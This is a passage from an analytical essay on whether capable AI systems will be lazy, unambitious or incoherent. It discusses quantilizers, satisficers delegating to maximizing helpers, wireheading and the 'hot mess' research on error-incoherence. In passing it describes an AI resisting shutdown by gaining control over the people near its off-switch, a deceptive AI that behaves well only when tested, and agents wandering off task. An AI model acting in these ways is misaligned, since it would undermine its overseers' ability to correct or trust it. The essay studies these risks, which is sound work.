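The example gives the helper a cost of only 2 because it leaves out the risk that the helper will turn on its maker. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this problem for any agent, human or artificial, that builds a more capable successor. The agent has to judge whether it can trust something more powerful than itself, and small errors in the goal it passes on may grow as the successor pursues that goal harder. Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly dismiss this, since their own book is about how hard it is to make a powerful AI want what its makers want. A lazy AI that enjoys its life therefore has a good reason not to build a helper that might destroy it.

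This deterrent works only if the AI cares about the future. An AI that only wants a single job done is satisfied once the helper is likely enough to do it, and doesn't mind what the helper does next. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the real problem with satisficers was that one may build a "maximising minion" to gather resources, which carries on unsupervised after the satisficer has what it wants.

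An effort-minimizer also has less reason to delegate when it wants very little. If the job took 1 unit of effort instead of 10, and building a helper took 2, it would do the job itself. But if the job had to be done every day, a helper would save effort from the third day on, because the AI would only have to build it once. As an AI gets better at building helpers, delegating will also save effort on smaller and smaller jobs.

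But the helper need not be a maximizer. Lazy people buy dishwashers, which do one job and stop. Delegation leads to disaster only if a tireless, open-ended helper is about as easy to get as a limited one, or if the lazy AI is careless about which it gets. Yudkowsky and Soares think relentless pursuit is the simpler design, but they offer little support for this.

An AI that keeps changing its mind could still be dangerous. It might never finish building a helper, but if it did, the helper needn't share its habits and could keep working after the AI had lost interest. An AI that wanted little could also do harm if it were careless in using the powers of persuasion that Cegłowski gives his imagined AI, which gets people to bring it brownies.

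### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents a more careful design for an AI that doesn't try too hard, the *quantilizer* of Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as how likely a human would be to take it in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility, then picks one at random from, say, the top 10 percent, weighted by their probabilities in the base distribution.

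Because the quantilizer chooses at random from the top tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great too. If a human would build a runaway helper one time in a million, this quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000. A satisficer has no such limit, because it may delegate to a maximizer if that would meet its goal, even if hardly any human would do so.

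The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions, because the factor of ten can apply each time. After six decisions, some sequences of actions could be a million times as likely as under the base distribution. The base distribution also has to be safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its mathematical results on power-seeking, using a base that gives every option the same weight. A quantilizer gets no human caution from such a base.

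A quantilizer may also not be capable enough to be worth the trouble. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) considers tasks where doing slightly better than a human is enough. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a generative model, such as a language model, is a natural source of the base distribution, but concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a co-author of *Risk-Averse AIs* said that how to train one is an open problem.

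Another approach is to give the AI a maximum as well as a minimum. The agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) can aim for a range of expected results. They avoid maximizing in more situations than a satisficer does. In the invented example, a range of 99 to 99.5 percent would rule out the tireless helper because it succeeds too often.

### Rewarding oneself

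The roommate's games and drugs suggest another way for a very intelligent mind to end up idle. Games give people a sense of achievement, and drugs can give them pleasure, even when they accomplish little. Electrodes in the brain can produce such feelings more directly, and some patients who could stimulate themselves have pressed the button obsessively. An AI that seeks reward might likewise alter whatever computes its reward so that it always gets the highest possible score, which AI researchers call *wireheading*. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach jokingly proposed the Lebowski theorem, according to which no superintelligent AI will bother with anything harder than hacking its own reward. The theorem is named after the idle hero of a Coen brothers film.

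This applies only to an AI that wants the reward itself. A paperclip maximizer would not change its own goal, because it would see that doing so leads to fewer paperclips. For the same reason, a man who wants his children to be safe won't take a pill that only makes him believe they are.

Even an AI that does want reward may not stay idle once it has hacked its reward, because it still has to keep people from switching it off or undoing the hack. Suppose it gets 1 unit of reward a day and has a 1 percent chance of being switched off each day. It can then expect about 100 units in total. Halving the risk would raise that to about 200, so it would benefit a lot from gaining control over the people near the switch. If its reward is a number with no upper limit, it could also use more memory to store a bigger number, and unlike the roommate, it may be able to get both the control and the memory.

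Perhaps the AI would find it easier to hack its own forecasts too, and make itself certain that nobody will ever switch it off. But if it uses its present forecasts to decide whether to do this, it will see that the change wouldn't lower the risk of being switched off. An AI that cares only about the next few moments of reward is less likely to act to protect its future, because almost all the benefit would come after those moments.

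An unambitious AI may well be harmless, but its developers would probably replace it. Yudkowsky similarly expects that OpenAI would replace an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody.

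## Do more capable AI systems pursue goals more consistently?

Developers would probably also replace an AI that kept losing track of its task, but the replacement might have the same problem. Some researchers think that incoherence comes with intelligence, so that a smarter model would be no easier to keep on task. However, AI agents can now finish jobs that take a person a week.

The evidence on this question is about incoherence and persistence. It is barely relevant to low ambition, because an AI can pursue a small goal as consistently as a large one. It is only indirectly relevant to effort aversion, because an agent that stops early may be avoiding work or may have lost track of its goal.

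### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which says that greater intelligence usually comes with less coherent behaviour. This resembles the strong version of the roommate argument, with incoherence in place of idleness. He tested the theory with a survey, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) later reported the survey alongside experiments on AI models.

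Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people who had or were pursuing PhDs, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which meant roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does, and how rarely it undermines itself. Nobody ranked both, and he didn't tell anyone his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that one group ranked as smarter were generally those that the other ranked as less coherent.

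He described this as a pilot experiment and warned that it collected the subjective opinions of a small group with similar backgrounds. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. He also thought that clever agents might only look less coherent, because people have more trouble working out what those agents are trying to do.

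The question probably added to the confusion, because having one goal is different from not undermining yourself. A woman who runs a business, raises two children and sings in a choir has more goals than a thermostat, but she isn't a mess if she fits them all in. The roommate might have scored well, since wanting to play *World of Warcraft* explains most of what he did.

One reader pointed out that the choice of organizations may have produced part of the pattern. An organization that is neither clever nor well coordinated is unlikely to become well known, so a list of well-known organizations will include some that got there through cleverness and others through coordination. The two traits can then look opposed within the list even if they are unrelated among organizations in general.

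### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave AI models the same question many times and split the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how much the answers scatter around their own average. For numerical answers, the average squared error is exactly the sum of two terms:

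*error = bias² + variance*

*error-incoherence = variance ÷ error*

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal, and variance with an AI that is a "hot mess".

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and two imaginary models each answer it twice:

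| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 86 and 94 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 14% |
| Newer | 96 and 102 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The older model averages 90, so its bias is 10, and each answer is 4 away from the average. The newer model averages 99, so its bias is 1, and each answer is 3 away from the average. The newer model's average is closer to the truth, its answers are less scattered, and its total error is less than a tenth of the older model's. But its error-incoherence is far higher, because its bias shrank much more than its variance did.

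The real experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the best models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions designed to reveal risky attitudes, such as a wish to survive. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. They used a version of the formula that works on probabilities for multiple choice, and recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed for software.

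Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. To check whether this was only because models guess on harder questions, which tend to take longer, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Instructing models to reason for longer, however, improved performance and made most models' errors slightly *more* consistent.

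*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation of the longer half's results that doesn't depend on the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whoever was answering. If so, the correlation is real but doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

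Larger Qwen3 models did better overall, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. As size increased, errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, they stayed about as consistent or became less so, though this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

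Averaging several independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If the newer model in the table averaged nine answers at a time, its variance would fall from 9 to 1, and its error-incoherence from 90 to 50 percent. Hägele and colleagues found the expected drop in variance when they averaged o4-mini's answers. Averaging is less helpful to an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

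### Is this incoherence at all?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, RobertM argues that error-incoherence tells us little about whether an AI pursues goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence close to 1, because nearly all of its error comes from variance. But it would make hardly any errors, and RobertM sees no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question, on the other hand, counts as perfectly coherent.

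RobertM also thought the paper's summary was selective, because in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Another objection was that the paper more or less assumes that AIs won't deceive their developers.

One of the paper's authors soon conceded part of this, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The research hadn't covered how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues write of "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also replaced their claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the narrower claim that scale doesn't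 imply more coherent errors.

A later reply from the authors defended the rest, arguing that RobertM's nearly perfect model would be comparatively good news because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. This is a reasonable point about takeovers, since a takeover would presumably require many copies to work towards the same end for a long time. But it depends on whether the scatter measured on exam questions carries over to goals.

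The authors also replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. RobertM's argument is stronger, because an AI that behaves well whenever people test it would show no such bias in the test. The only errors there would be unintended mistakes, which could easily look random.

On model size, the paper reports that greater intelligence went with more incoherence in two of its three settings, the opinion survey and the mathematical valley. Results were mixed in the third, the only one that tests language models on real questions. The finding about length is stronger. When the models of 2025 failed at long tasks, they tended to fail differently each time, which is some evidence against expecting every failure to serve a hidden goal.

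### A powerful mess

Several people who replied to the original survey thought that the danger from an agent depends on how much influence it has over its surroundings, rather than on how coherently it pursues a single goal. A human, for example, has far more conflicting wants than an amoeba but kills huge numbers of amoebas just by cleaning the sink.

Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated something like this. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly a product:

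*effective capability ≈ total capability × coherent fraction*

An agent's coherent fraction is the share of its capability that it applies consistently to its objective. Suppose one agent has a capability of 100, in arbitrary units, and applies 60 percent of it, for an effective capability of 60. Its successor has a capability of 1,000 but applies only 20 percent, for an effective capability of 200. The successor is much less coherent but more than three times as effective. The coherent fraction would have to fall to 6 percent to cancel out the tenfold gain in capability.

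So even if the hot mess theory is true, more intelligent AI could still be better at achieving its goals. By the same formula, if a roommate were a thousand times as capable as his neighbour but worked on a project only one day a month, he would put in about 33 times as much effective capability as the neighbour working every day. Some projects would fail if neglected for a month, however, and taking over the world against human opposition is presumably one of them.

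The formula also leaves out the harm that incoherent effort can do, because it counts such effort as merely wasted. Incoherent effort can undo earlier progress, as when someone saves all month and then gambles the money away, and it can hurt bystanders. Hägele and colleagues expect some AI failures to resemble industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down. Cegłowski's paperclip maximizer, which gives up its factory for poems about paperclips, is a less harmful example of the same kind of distraction.

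### Preferences and long tasks

Other evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming more consistent. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, and checked whether a single set of scores could account for the choices. Such scores fit the choices of larger models better, and these models less often had circular preferences like the pizza customer's. But these are stated preferences, which a model might not act on. Consistent preferences also don't have to be ambitious, since someone can consistently rank brownies above everything else.

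Long tasks are closer to a test of conduct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, and the AI may take more or less time than a person would.

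METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task the best models can manage is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year if the trend holds.

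Tasks like these are hard for an incoherent agent because each step is another chance to lose track of its goal. If a week's work takes 400 steps and the agent has a 1 percent chance at each step of losing track permanently, it would finish less than 2 percent of the time. To finish half the time, it would have to cut that risk below 0.2 percent per step, or notice its lapses and recover from them.

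The trend is more reliable than the exact time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian adds that equal multiples don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

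This is compatible with the finding that errors become less consistent on long tasks. Time horizons depend on how often an agent fails, while error-incoherence measures how inconsistent its remaining failures are. An agent can fail less often even as those failures become less consistent, like the newer model in the table.

METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are weak evidence of incoherence, because an agent can stick to such a task from start to finish and still do it badly.

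OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough check on whether agents fail mainly by drifting off course. If an agent were equally likely to go astray in each hour's worth of work, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. A 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks would then imply about 21 percent on the longer ones, but the October figure is 35 percent. The March figure for the longer tasks is also higher than squaring would predict, at 13 percent instead of about 5 percent.

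Success therefore seems to fall less with task length than it would if agents drifted steadily. The kind of task matters a lot. The estimated success rate is 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. This check is crude because researchers choose which jobs to give their agents and may pick the long ones that suit agents best.

### Wandering off

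Agents sometimes abandon a task for something unrelated. In October 2024, while Anthropic was recording a demonstration of Claude operating a computer to write code, Claude stopped and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. This is about as close as a real system has come to Cegłowski's jokes, but it is a single anecdote about a model that is now two years old.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes a more ordinary failure. Its author regularly sees Claude start from a clear description of a software feature and then, late in a long session, build something that doesn't solve the original problem, because it has lost track of the purpose while dealing with requirements that came up along the way. The post separates this from two other failures that might look equally incoherent. An agent may never check for a danger it could easily have discovered,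 or it may take the danger into account and go ahead anyway.

The post proposes a test but reports no results. The test is to take a case where an agent failed and restate the goal just before the crucial decision. If the agent then decides correctly, it had only lost track of the goal. The author predicts that restating the goal would fix many failures on long tasks.

A similar test would help with the roommate. Daily reminders from a friend might get him through his degree if he meant to finish it and kept forgetting, but they would only annoy him if he never wanted it. Reminding an AI agent is easy, because the software around the model can repeat the goal as often as its developers like. Incoherence that comes from forgetting the goal may therefore be one of the easier obstacles for companies to remove, and they have strong commercial reasons to try.

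Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a sufficiently intelligent agent might use its intelligence to become more coherent. He thought it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started rising together. The growth in time horizons could be that sign, but it is hard to tell, because an agent could manage longer tasks by becoming more capable, by applying a larger fraction of its capability coherently, or both.
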